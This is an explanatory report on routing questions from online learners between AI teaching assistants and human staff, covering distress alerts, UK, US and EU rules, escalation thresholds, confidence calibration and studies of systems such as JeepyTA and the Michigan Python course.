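In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, lists signs of distress that learner-facing products should detect. Some are in the learner's words, such as mentions of suicide, self-harm, depression or psychosis, and phrases like "no one will help". Others are patterns of use, including a sudden rise in requests for help, spikes in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session.

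Several of these signs would be weak evidence in an online course. Learners with jobs often study at night, and requests for help rise sharply before deadlines. Psychology students write about depression because it is on the syllabus, and a programming student may ask how to kill a child process. A learner in real trouble might give little sign of it, writing only that they no longer need an extension.

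When a product detects distress, the Department for Education's standards describe a tiered response in which it can point the learner to support pages or alert the institution's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for protecting learners from harm. The supplier should collect the lead's contact details during setup and confirm them before the product goes live. High-risk alerts should arrive "within an agreed timescale". The standards don't specify a time limit, so each institution has to agree on one with its supplier.

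The standards also cover the wording of the reply, which should always direct the learner to human help (teachers, family, peers or a crisis service) and never suggest secrecy. It should be "non-validating and non-pathologising", which presumably rules out both agreeing that nobody cares and telling the learner that they have depression. Elsewhere the standards discourage statements like "I think" and conversations that draw out personal feelings. An assistant that followed all this would give the crisis contacts, say who will receive the message and when, and leave a trained person to assess how serious the danger is, rather than question the learner itself.

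These standards are guidance, so a supplier doesn't break the law simply by missing one, though some overlap with legal duties, such as those on data protection. Their status may change, because in November 2026 the government consulted on a certification scheme for education technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that participation may become a legal requirement if uptake is low. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) confirms that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools.

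Schools in England have firmer obligations under *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the statutory safeguarding guidance. According to Mondaq's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), the version in effect since September 2026 requires a senior leader to review the school's filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year, with help from the safeguarding lead and IT support. Neither document is written mainly for universities that teach adults online, so such a university would have to name its own equivalent of the safeguarding lead, probably someone in student support.

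### How many alerts to expect

The English standards set no minimum rate for detecting distressed learners, and none of the accuracy tests in the previous section measured how many the software detected.

Staff should therefore ask a supplier what share of urgent messages the detector catches and what share of ordinary messages it wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure is nearly useless because, if 1% of messages are urgent, a detector that never raises an alert is 99% accurate.

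Suppose learners send 2,000 messages in a term, about as many as Jill Watson received in one online course. Assume 1% are urgent and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These percentages are made up for the example.

The detector finds 18 of the 20 urgent messages and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980. Staff therefore receive 117 alerts, of which only 15% are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the proportion of messages that are urgent, s is the proportion of urgent messages that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of ordinary messages that it wrongly flags. Because p is so small here, even a modest f makes most alerts false.

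Over a 15-week term, 117 alerts come to about eight a week. At two minutes each, they would take just under four hours to read, compared with about 67 hours for all 2,000 messages. The reading time is a smaller concern than the risk that someone who has just dismissed six false alarms in a row will skim the next alert.

Staff could ask for a stricter setting, which might flag only 1% of ordinary messages and catch 70% of urgent ones. False alarms would fall to about 20, but missed urgent messages would rise from two to six. A looser setting might catch 95% of urgent messages and flag 15% of the rest. It would find one more learner in trouble than the original setting, but it would add 198 false alarms, which would take between six and seven hours to read. Many people would consider the extra reading worthwhile for messages about suicide, but it probably isn't for messages about exam stress.

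These calculations also assume that staff know the detector's true rates, which they could not learn from a single term. Even if they knew that it had caught 18 of 20 urgent messages, a 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 70% to 97%. The two missed messages would also be hard to find among the 1,883 that raised no alert. Someone who read 200 of those at random would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to test the detector before term with messages written by counsellors for the purpose, including indirect ones, mixed with ordinary course questions.

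### Who reads the alerts at night

An office open 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128. If urgent messages arrived evenly around the clock, about 15 of the 20 in the example would come outside office hours. A wait like the 13.5-hour average in the Michigan course is tolerable for help with a sorting problem, but not for a learner who has mentioned suicide.

A service shared across the university would be a more practical way to cover the gap than relying on the instructor or hiring somebody for one course. It would be unreasonable to ask the instructor, because instructors are rarely trained for it and one person can't be on call every night of a term. One course produces only about six alerts a week outside office hours, too few to justify paying somebody to stay awake for them. Forty courses of this size would produce about 45 alerts a day, of which about seven would be real, and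 that is enough work to justify trained readers on a rota. The readers could wake a senior colleague for the most serious messages and leave the rest until morning.

A university that can't pay for night staff can still run an assistant, but it should tell learners that staff aren't available overnight. The assistant should give crisis contacts immediately and say when staff will read the message, for instance at 9 a.m. Saying only that "someone has been notified" could be dangerous, because a learner who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. The assistant also needs crisis contacts for the places where its learners live, since an online learner may live in another country, where the university's usual number is no use.

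### Instructor contact in US online courses

US colleges have a legal reason to keep instructors in touch with online students. The rules for federal student aid distinguish distance education from correspondence courses. As of June 2026, *§ 600.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, requires distance education to support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors.

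The regulation defines an instructor as "an individual responsible for delivering course content" who meets the qualifications set by the college's accrediting agency. Software is not an individual, so on a plain reading its answers don't count as interaction with an instructor, however good they are. The regulation lists "interactive computer-assisted instruction" as a form of academic engagement, separately from interacting with an instructor. Time spent with an assistant could therefore help show that a student is taking part in the course, but it would not show that anyone is teaching them.

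A reply from a human teaching assistant may not count either. An undergraduate who answers escalated questions may lack the required qualifications or may not be responsible for delivering the course.

To be substantive, interaction must engage students in teaching, learning and assessment, and it must include at least two of five activities: direct instruction, assessing or giving feedback on coursework, answering questions about course content, leading group discussions, and other activities that the accrediting agency approves. The rule allows an AI assistant to take over most of the question answering and some of the feedback, but instructors would then have to do enough of the other activities themselves, for example by teaching a weekly live session and leading the discussion forum.

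To meet the definition of regular interaction, a college must both offer substantive interaction on a predictable schedule and monitor how students are doing. An instructor must step in "promptly and proactively" when the monitoring shows a need or when a student asks. This comes close to a legal right to escalation, although it concerns teaching rather than personal emergencies, and the definition does not set a number of hours for "promptly".

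A button for requesting a person would not meet the rule by itself. The regulation describes interaction in correspondence courses as limited, not regular and substantive, and "primarily initiated by the student". An online course in which instructors spoke only to students who pressed the button could start to fit that description. *Regular and Substantive Interaction*, a brief on the rule, warns that a college may have to repay student aid if a review finds that more than 50% of its courses or enrolments are correspondence.

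### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties for education apply only to four uses that it classes as high-risk. Limante (2026), a legal officer in the European Commission's AI Office, lists them in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assessing the level of education a person will receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

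The next table applies that list to tasks an AI teaching assistant might do. The plagiarism entry is based on an example from Limante. The other entries are interpretations of the legal text, and a regulator or court could reject them.

| What the assistant does | Is it a listed high-risk use? |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about content or deadlines | No |
| Gives grades, or proposes them to an instructor | Yes |
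| Judges a student's work and chooses the next exercise | Probably, because the result steers learning |
| Decides which level of course a student may enter | Yes |
| Looks for cheating during a test | Yes |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | No |
| Passes questions to staff | No, unless it is part of a system with a listed use |

Debugging hints are a hard case because the assistant has to judge whether the student's program works, which could count as evaluating a learning outcome. A hint on one practice exercise affects a student's future much less than a grade does, but a university should take legal advice before relying on this difference.

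Human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The class depends on the purpose the provider intends, and having a person in the process doesn't change that purpose. Software that proposes grades is still high-risk even if an instructor approves every one. The guidelines would also treat linked components as one system when they jointly influence a decision, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting the grading tool from the chat. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and may change.

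Exemptions cover, for example, narrow procedural tasks and work that only prepares for a human assessment. A tool that sorted regrade requests by assignment number might qualify. But a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so an assistant that grades work and also builds a profile of each student's abilities would probably not be exempt.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For software that proposes grades, an instructor must be able to question a grade, change it and turn the tool off, so an "approve" button alone would not be enough. Article 14 does not require staff to check every answer to every course question.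 Universities that use high-risk systems also have duties, which Limante says include human oversight, staff training and keeping logs.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for educational uses until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new date is fixed and does not depend on when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems already on the market by that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but there are special rules for systems meant for public authorities. Public universities should check whether those rules apply to them.

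Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in education, with limited exceptions and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A distress detector that reads only the words of a message therefore appears to fall outside the ban, while one that analyses a learner's webcam image or tone of voice could fall within it.

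Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Georgia Tech hid the fact that Jill Watson was an AI in 2016, which would be hard to reconcile with that duty in an EU course today. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for AI tools that only assist a human representative who delivers the final response. On that reading, an assistant that posts its own answers would require the notice, but an AI draft that an instructor edits and posts would not.

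## Sorting other questions by difficulty and confidence

Once grade disputes, extension requests and signs of distress go straight to staff, most remaining messages are ordinary course questions that either the AI or a person could answer. Routing these requires an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong and a threshold above which a person takes over. A short calculation gives the threshold, but the estimate is harder to get. Researchers have mostly tested estimation methods on stored questions, exam answers and forum posts, not on learners in a live online course.

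### When escalation is worth its cost

Let *a* be the probability that the AI answers a question wrongly and *h* the probability that a member of staff does. Let *w* be the cost of a wrong answer and *e* the cost of an escalation, which covers staff time and the learner's wait. If the AI answers, the expected cost is *aw*. If staff answer, it is *hw* + *e*. Escalation is cheaper when *aw* > *hw* + *e*, and dividing by *w* gives the rule:

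*a* > *h* + *e*/*w*

A question should go to staff when the AI's error probability exceeds the staff error probability plus the burden of an escalation divided by the harm of a wrong answer. The burden and harm can be measured in any common unit, because only their ratio matters. If staff are wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 0.05 + 1/10, or 15%.

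The next table applies this to 100 invented questions, with a wrong answer costing 10 and an escalation costing 1.

| Questions | AI error | Cost if the AI answers | Cost if staff answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 30 | 90 |
| 25 | 20% | 50 | 37.5 |
| 15 | 50% | 75 | 22.5 |
| All 100 | 15.5% | 155 | 150 |

Having staff answer every question is barely better than having the AI answer every question. Sending only the 40 harder questions to staff lowers the total to 90, so nearly all the benefit of human help comes from choosing the right questions. The hardest 15 account for 52.5 of the 65 points saved.

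That saving depends on staff being good at hard questions. If their error rate on the hardest 15 is 40% instead of 5%, each one costs 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5 when staff answer it. Each also costs 0.5 × 10 = 5 when the AI answers it, so escalating these questions saves nothing, and the total is 142.5 either way. A 5% error rate may be optimistic even for ordinary questions. In the Python test by Van Mullem and colleagues, educators working under time pressure averaged only 2.92 out of 5 when their answers were compared with an expert's, although a low score can mean that an answer was incomplete rather than wrong.

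The penalty for escalating also depends on the wait. If it is 2 because staff are asleep, the threshold rises to 25% and the AI should answer the 25 middling questions itself. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 20, perhaps because the question concerns an exam, the threshold falls to 10%. Each escalation also lengthens the queue for the next learner, which the formula leaves out because it covers one question at a time.

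The idea behind the rule is old. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on programs that can decline to answer, for a specified penalty, back to Chow in 1970. Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for what the human experts are good at, which *h* represents in the formula.

### Question type and difficulty

The simplest signal is the type of question. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, describe an assistant for a French university course on database design that sorts questions by fixed rules. It decides whether a student wants a concept defined, explained, illustrated, compared or identified by scoring each type on clues in the wording: three points for an action verb, two for a logical connector, four for a discourse marker and five for a sentence pattern.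 The assistant picks the highest-scoring type if it has at least three points. If no type reaches three, it labels the question uncertain and asks a language model to decide. It also asks the language model when several types reach three.

Brisson and colleagues tested the rules on 195 questions that 24 students asked over three weeks. When the program matched a question to a type and a course concept, 73% of its matches were right, but it left many questions unmatched. The free language models they compared varied widely, and their wrong answers came with no warning. With fixed rules, staff can at least see which clue led to a decision. But the rules use only a question's wording, so "Can you explain why I lost marks?" looks like a request for an explanation even though it may be the start of a grade dispute.

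A system can estimate a question's difficulty from an instructor's label, the share of past students who got a related exercise wrong, or a language model's rating. All three can mislead because a question that is hard for students may be easy for the AI, or the reverse.

One test suggests that question difficulty and AI confidence are only loosely connected. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) describe work with Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, on software that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly and leaves doubtful predictions to a teacher. To gauge its confidence, they ran each prediction repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the results varied. Question difficulty, pupil ability and similar measures explained less than 4% of that variation in a linear analysis, and at most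 23% in a more flexible one. The software was predicting pupils' answers, not answering their questions, so these percentages don't carry over to a teaching assistant. They are still a good reason for staff who have the AI's measured error rate on each type of question to use it, rather than assume the AI gets the hard questions wrong.

### Whether retrieval found a source

An assistant that answers from course materials can also check whether it found anything relevant. Relevance is usually measured by cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the embeddings of the question and the passage point in the same direction. If the best passage scores below a set minimum, the program treats the question as having no source. Developers can also let the model judge relevance. Jill Watson and *BLADE* (2026), an assistant in a campus course on language processing, are both instructed to say so when they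 find no relevant source.

A high score shows that a passage is about the right topic, but the passage may contain only part of the answer. *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Verşebeniuc, Elands and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant at Maastricht University that explains the rules for student projects. It scored 88% on a measure of whether relevant passages ranked near the top, but the passages it retrieved supported only 42% of the sentences in the reference answers.

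The rule on missed meetings, for example, let students skip one meeting across the first two phases of a project and one in the third. Missing two lowered their grade, and missing three meant no grade. Only 7 of the 64 students in the trial understood the rule. An assistant that found only the sentence about the first two phases would have a relevant source but could still give harmful advice.

The Maastricht assistant therefore uses a language model for two further checks. The first compares the draft with the retrieved text, and the program writes a new draft if any claims are unsupported. The second checks whether the draft answers the question. If it doesn't, the program rewrites the question and searches again. After a set number of failed attempts, it asks the student to clarify. A course could use the same limit to trigger escalation. Even with these checks, the system was not dependable,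 since the retrieved text supported only 43% of the claims in its answers. However, the researchers ran their trial in June 2024 with GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

Brisson and colleagues found that similarity search alone did not reliably recover the material an instructor would use. Their assistant instead fetches passages by label, such as the definition of a particular concept. If the required passage doesn't exist, the assistant tells the student what topics it covers and asks them to rephrase. Rephrasing helps if the wording caused the failure, but if the course materials have a gap, the student will keep getting the same message.

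### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The most detailed recent test of model confidence in education is *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which examined three confidence measures in marking. Seven open models judged whether students' science answers met items in a marking scheme. Each judgement was a yes or a no, so the measures could be compared directly.

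For *stated confidence*, the model gives a number from 1 to 10 with its verdict, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For *repeated answers*, they ask the model the same question five times, with some randomness, and use the share of votes for the majority verdict. For *token probability*, they use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. If the verdict is yes, they add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing "yes".

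To score calibration, the researchers sorted the verdicts into ten confidence bands, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. The average gap was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for repeated answers and 0.235 for token probability. Stated confidence needed the least computation and was also the best calibrated, but it still differed from accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

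Nearly all the errors in confidence would matter to a routing rule, because most scores are high. Across stated confidence and token probability, 86% of scores were above 0.8, while the models' average accuracy on each set of questions was between about 70% and 78%. A course that escalated only answers scoring below 0.8 would miss most of the mistakes. Asking a model five times and taking a vote worked no better, since 89.5% of the votes were unanimous. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, at least about one in seven unanimous verdicts must also have been wrong. Repeated asking can expose a random slip, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

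The researchers also calculated how much of the marking could be automated if at most 10% of the automated verdicts were allowed to be wrong. With stated confidence, the larger models could mark 31% of the short science answers, 17% of the electronics answers and 4% of the long chemistry answers. With repeated votes, the figure was 0.4% at best.

Answers to course questions are harder to check this way because they are not simply yes or no. Two correct explanations may share few words, so a program has to compare their meaning, usually with another model. Token probability is also harder to interpret. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) computes it over the whole answer, so an unusual but correct phrase could lower the score.

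Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. *I-CALM* (2026) links this to benchmarks that reward lucky guesses but give no credit for declining to answer, and to training on human ratings, which can amplify confident language. Still, 2022 research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that models' confidence followed their accuracy to some extent, though it was too high on particularly difficult tasks. A routing rule most needs to catch these difficult questions.

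Disagreement can also be a false alarm. Teachers differ over what a student has misunderstood and how to respond, so two different hints may both be reasonable. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) tries a different approach, in which the program considers several possible situations, such as different mistakes the student may have made, and picks the reply with the highest expected usefulness across them.

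### What poor calibration does to the rule

In the example of 100 questions, suppose the assistant reports half its true error rate: 2.5%, 10% and 25% for the three groups. With the threshold at 15%, only the hardest 15 questions go to staff, and the total cost rises from 90 to 102.5. If it reports a quarter of its true error rate, no questions go to staff and the cost is 155. Too little confidence does less harm at first. If the assistant reports double its true error rate, no decisions change, but if it reports more than triple, every question goes to staff and the cost is 150.

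Staff can correct a consistent distortion by moving the threshold. For example, an assistant that always reports half its error rate needs a threshold of 7.5%. A score that ranks questions wrongly is a worse problem because no threshold can fix it. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, sending staff the 40 least confident answers would be the same as picking 40 at random, and the total would be 153.

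Researchers measure the ordering with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The three groups in the example have an AUC of about 0.78. In the marking study, the average AUCs for the three measures ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, and the best single result for any model was 0.728. A course that relied on confidence alone would therefore probably save much less than the example suggests.

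To set a threshold, staff need a set of past questions with rated answers. *Answering the Wrong Question* tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on such a set and picks the one with the fewest mistakes, counting both right answers withheld and wrong answers given. This weights both mistakes equally, which would be a poor choice for most courses.

Under the costs in the example, escalating a right answer costs an extra 1.5, made up of 1 for the escalation and 0.5 for the chance that staff get it wrong. Failing to escalate a wrong answer costs 8.5 more than escalating it. If staff weighted these two mistakes equally, they would escalate only the questions the AI is more likely to get wrong than right, so the AI would answer all 25 questions with a 20% error rate. Staff can use the same search with weights of 1.5 and 8.5, or weights based on their own costs, and should repeat it whenever the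 model changes.

### A learner's repeated failure

When a learner keeps failing, that is evidence that the help so far hasn't worked, however confident the assistant is. The simplest measure is the number of consecutive failed attempts. Wang (2026), in *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, examined whether a statistical model could do better than this count.

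The data came from an introductory programming course in autumn 2025. They covered 2,993 failing submissions by 215 students, each made after at least one earlier attempt at the same task. Wang's models predicted persistent failure, meaning that the next two attempts would also fail. The models used scores, the time since the last attempt, the amount of code changed, the structure of the code and which exercise it was. Wang tested them on students whose records were not used in training.

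Logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, reached an AUC of 0.681, and neural networks were not clearly better. Its AUC on individual lab exercises ranged from 0.429, which is worse than chance, to 0.714.

Wang then compared ways of choosing whom to help when staff capacity is limited. The test data contained 555 occasions, 222 of them followed by persistent failure. If staff could look at 111 occasions (20%), ranking students by consecutive failures would find 75 of the 222, compared with 66 for logistic regression, 62 for a neural network that used each student's history across tasks, and about 44 for random choice. Counting failures also found the most cases when staff could look at 10%. The neural network found one more case than counting did at 5%, and both models found more at 50%. This part of the test included only 42 students, so some of these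 differences may be due to chance, but a course with few staff could reasonably start by counting failures.

However, a count of failures needs a sensible cut-off. An alert after two failures in a row would have covered 97.7% of the occasions, because most students in the data were already failing repeatedly. The neural network with a fixed risk threshold selected 17.8% of occasions and caught only 25.2% of persistent failures.

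Students who stop trying are a more serious gap. Wang could not determine the outcome on 238 of the 2,993 occasions because the student had not passed and had made fewer than two further attempts. Some of these students had probably given up and may have most needed help from a person, but the results exclude them. A count of failures also stops rising when a student quits, so staff need a separate check for learners who stop submitting after a failure. The count may also make a student look as if they are struggling when they are submitting every small change to see the test results.

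Wang's design also uses predicted risk to decide how much help the AI gives. A low-risk student gets a prompt to check their own work, a medium-risk student gets a reminder of the concept and one small step, and a high-risk student gets a hint about a particular place in the code. If five versions of the prediction model disagree strongly, the AI should suggest a check instead of a single diagnosis. None of the 136 test cases reached Wang's threshold for disagreement, so this safeguard was never used. The whole study replayed decisions on old records, and no learner received help as a result, so it can't show whether stepping in at these moments would have helped.

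### Earlier attempts to predict which posts need an instructor

The evidence closest to online courses predates today's language models. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) can have thousands of learners and only a few staff, so researchers tried to predict which forum posts an instructor should answer.

For *Learning Instructor Intervention from MOOC Forums*, Chandrasekaran, Kan and colleagues (2015) collected 26,643 discussion threads from 61 Coursera courses. Instructors or their helpers had replied in 29% of the threads. They replied in about half of the exam threads but only 27% of the homework threads. The researchers trained a program on the words in each thread, its length, the forum it came from and similar features.

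On 14 of the courses, the best version found 79% of the threads that staff had answered, and staff had answered 46% of the threads it flagged. Its F1 score, a common way to combine the two figures (twice their product divided by their sum), was about 55 out of 100, compared with 53 for flagging every thread.

The task was difficult partly because the program had to learn from what instructors had done, which is a poor record of what students needed. Staff replied in 76% of threads in two courses and in none in another. If an instructor was too busy to reply, the data recorded the thread as not needing a reply. When three experienced teachers judged 13 threads for themselves, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Later work looked for better clues. *Using Discourse Signals for Robust Instructor Intervention Prediction* (2016) looked at how confused students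 hedge and hypothesise, and *When to reply?* (2019) allowed for instructors who hold back on purpose so that students can debate.

In *Towards Generalizable Detection of Urgency of Discussion Forum Posts*, Švábenský, Baker and colleagues (2023) had people rate from 1 to 7 how urgently each post needed a reply, which avoids copying instructors' habits. A student's self-introduction got a 1, a question about the date of the next quiz got a 5, and a report that the website was down and the student couldn't submit the midterm got a 7. The researchers used 3,503 posts from nine University of Pennsylvania MOOCs to train programs to predict urgency, then tested the programs on 29,604 posts from Stanford.

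On urgent posts, the best F1 score fell from 0.42 at Pennsylvania to 0.28 at Stanford. About 16% of the Stanford posts were urgent, so flagging every post would also have scored 0.28. The average over all posts was much higher, at 0.78, because most posts were not urgent and the program recognised those well. The researchers got better overall results when they flagged a post at a predicted probability of 10 or 15% instead of 50%. The definition of urgent matters too. *Multidimensional classification of posts for online course discussion forum curation* (2025) counts a rating of 4 as urgent, although a 4 means the post is neutral and worth a reply only if there is time to spare.

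Urgent questions also do not always need a person. An assistant with the course schedule could answer the question about the quiz immediately, but only staff could extend the midterm deadline. A course that used these old ratings to train a routing rule would send staff many questions that the AI can now handle.

### How JeepyTA sorts forum posts

Ryan Baker, who co-wrote the urgency study, also helped develop JeepyTA, the University of Pennsylvania's assistant, which combines several of these signals on a course forum. In *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning*, Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues describe the first version, which they used in a graduate course on educational data mining. It compared each new question with 279 stored questions and answers. If the best match scored below 0.70, a threshold the developers chose by observation, GPT-3.5 could still answer general questions from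 its own knowledge, so a failed search did not guarantee that a person would take over. The developers instructed GPT-3.5 to send students to the instructor or a teaching assistant when the stored answer did not fit the question.

Besides using the threshold, the developers held every answer for staff review throughout the first semester. Staff received an email and could approve, edit or reject the answer. The OECD chapter on JeepyTA reports that staff approved 22 of the 89 replies JeepyTA attempted. The other 67 were not necessarily wrong, since staff may have preferred to write their own, but an approval rate of about one in four was a strong reason not to let JeepyTA post unsupervised.

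Replies still became faster. The AI wrote each draft in about 40 seconds, and staff approved the successful ones in 38 minutes on average. The median wait for any reply was 2.23 hours, compared with 7.09 hours in the same course a year earlier. The median wait for replies that staff wrote themselves also fell, to 4.14 hours. The chapter credits JeepyTA with freeing staff time. This is plausible, but the two classes had different students and forum software, and the authors were evaluating their own system.

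Instructors can now choose which forum categories JeepyTA answers in and whether its replies there need approval. They can change these settings during the term, for example to hold only answers about course logistics. In some deployments, separate models determine whether a reply appears at once or waits for the instructor. Category settings are easy to understand, but they depend on students posting in the right place. A model that checks the post itself could catch an extension request under "technical help", but it will also make mistakes. Before relying on such a model, staff should test it on a set of past replies and count those it would have released but they would have rejected.

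When the materials lack a detail such as a room or a due date, JeepyTA refers the student to a human teaching assistant, the instructor or the official course documents. The referral is only advice, as it was with Jill Watson, but the question stays on the forum, where staff can find and answer it.

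## When students ask for a person themselves

Students know whether they are still stuck after reading an answer, which no confidence score can show, and they can ask for a person if the software offers a way to do it. The fullest evidence on how students use such an option comes from the online Python course at Michigan, where Phung and colleagues recorded every request to the instructor and found only 16. Most other studies cover online office hours or campus courses, or are surveys of where students look for help. They can suggest why students hold back, but not how many more would ask if the option worked differently.

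### What happened in the Michigan course

The course was part of an online master's degree and had 14 programming questions over four weeks. Students could resubmit each assignment and keep their best score, so most ended up with full marks. For each question, a student could get one planning hint, three debugging hints and one optimisation hint from GPT-4o. Students could rate each hint as helpful or unhelpful.

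The option to ask an instructor appeared only after a student rated a hint unhelpful. The student could add a note about what was still wrong, and saw a message that a reply might take up to 24 hours. The instructor saw the oldest open request first, with the AI hint and the student's notebook, comments and note, but not the student's name. The instructor wrote a single reply, and the software notified the student by email.

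Of the 82 students, 71 asked for hints. They received 673 and rated 146 of them (22%) unhelpful. Nine students escalated 16 of those 146 (11%) to a person. All 16 were about debugging, where students rated 26% of hints unhelpful.

Students differed greatly in how often they asked for a person, which the 11% figure does not show. To see what led to a request, the researchers compared the 16 escalated cases with 30 that the same nine students had not escalated. If all 46 were hints that these students had rated unhelpful, as the comparison implies, then the nine escalated about a third of the hints they disliked. The other students disliked about 100 hints and escalated none. It seems that most of the class never used the button, however bad the hint.

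All the students kept coding while they waited for a reply, which took 13.5 hours on average, and in 14 of the 16 cases they did so within the first hour. They also watched lecture videos in 12 cases and asked the AI for more hints in about half. They solved only four of the 16 problems before the instructor replied. Phung and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the students needed help. But they don't report how many students solved the problem after the reply, so it's unclear how much the instructor's help achieved.

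### Why only seven replies were good

One of the researchers, an experienced Python teacher, judged the instructor's replies by the criteria used for the AI hints. A reply failed if it was incorrect, uninformative, unclear or aimed at the wrong problem. Seven of the 16 replies passed. When the AI hint had been incorrect, one of the seven replies passed, compared with six of the nine when the hint had failed for another reason.

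This doesn't show that the instructor was worse than the AI. Students escalated only questions that the AI had already failed to answer to their satisfaction, so these were probably harder than average, and seven good replies to them are a real gain. The standard was also strict, since a reply that fixed the bug but left out something the student wanted to know could count as a failure. Still, the staff error rate in the cost rule from the previous section should be estimated from escalated questions.

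The poor results after incorrect hints have several possible explanations. The bugs may have been hard for anyone to diagnose in the 18 minutes or so that instructors spent on each request. Instructors also couldn't ask the student questions. And the incorrect hint, shown beside the student's code, could have misled them. Phung and colleagues expected instructors to be wary of the hint because they knew the student had rejected it, but the study did not test this, for example by hiding the hint in half of the cases. Their most practical suggestion is that instructors should get the student's code working before writing feedback, which would expose many wrong diagnoses.

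These counts are small. A 95% confidence interval for seven in 16 runs from about 23% to 67%. If the correctness of the hint made no difference to the reply, a split as uneven as one in seven against six in nine would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. One instructor wrote all the replies, so they may reflect that person's strengths and weaknesses. A single researcher judged both the hints and the replies, and could have been stricter about the same awkward cases both times. The study did not measure learning. Only 16 students answered the survey at the end of the course, and none of them complained about the system.

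### Does waiting put students off?

Phung and colleagues think the delay helps explain the low number of requests, since a student could get an AI hint in 20 seconds but might wait up to 24 hours for a person. They cite *Too long to wait and not much to do*, in which Gao, Lynch and Heckman studied online office hours in a programming course with 303 students in autumn 2020. Students joined an online queue and met staff on Zoom when their turn came.

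The best-known number from that study is 49 minutes, the time by which about half of the requests that students eventually cancelled had been cancelled. The researchers modelled the share of these requests still open after *t* minutes as 0.875e^(−0.012*t*), which falls to about one half at 49 minutes. The figure applies only to cancelled requests, which the study's counts imply were about 30% of the 3,130 total. Some of the students who cancelled may have solved the problem themselves rather than given up.

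Waits are often long when demand for help is highest. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (2026) cites studies of the same queueing software in which waits near deadlines could exceed an hour and some students left without help. A live queue also demands more of students than the Michigan system did, because they have to be available when called, while a student who sends a written request can do other things until the reply comes. Gao and colleagues suspected that some students treated the queue like a written request, joining in the morning to hold a place and then getting on with their day.

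Even short delays may matter. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 12 AI tutors for a graduate admissions test and found that students wrote fewer messages to the slower ones, although the slowest took only 31 seconds on average. The tutors also differed in other ways, so speed may not be the cause. In the Michigan course, delay can't fully explain why nine students escalated and the others didn't, because they all saw the same 24-hour notice.

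### Fear of looking foolish

Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, surveyed students in a graduate AI programming course in South Korea, taught through live online sessions. Before the assistant was available, 58% said they had held back from asking a human instructor a question because they felt uncomfortable, feared being a burden or thought the question might seem silly. These students later asked the assistant an average of 13.2 questions each, compared with 7.8 for the rest. They were also more likely to say they felt more comfortable asking it than asking a human teaching assistant.

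The 472 students who took part asked the assistant 3,869 questions, while the previous year's class asked staff 144 on a question-and-answer site. The researchers conclude that the assistant was more approachable. The ratio of more than 25 to one exaggerates the difference, because it counts each follow-up to the assistant separately. Counting the 916 conversations instead gives a ratio of about six to one. The two classes also had different students, and software that answers instantly attracts questions even from students who wouldn't be embarrassed to ask staff.

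The students who most need a person's help may be too afraid to ask for it. Gray and Hobbs (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, review research in which confident students were more likely to ask for help but gained the least from it. Instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) reported fewer visits to their office hours, and one thought that some students stayed away because they were ashamed of having used AI and afraid that staff would find out. If that instructor is right, this would be a problem for any course that sends students from an AI to a person.

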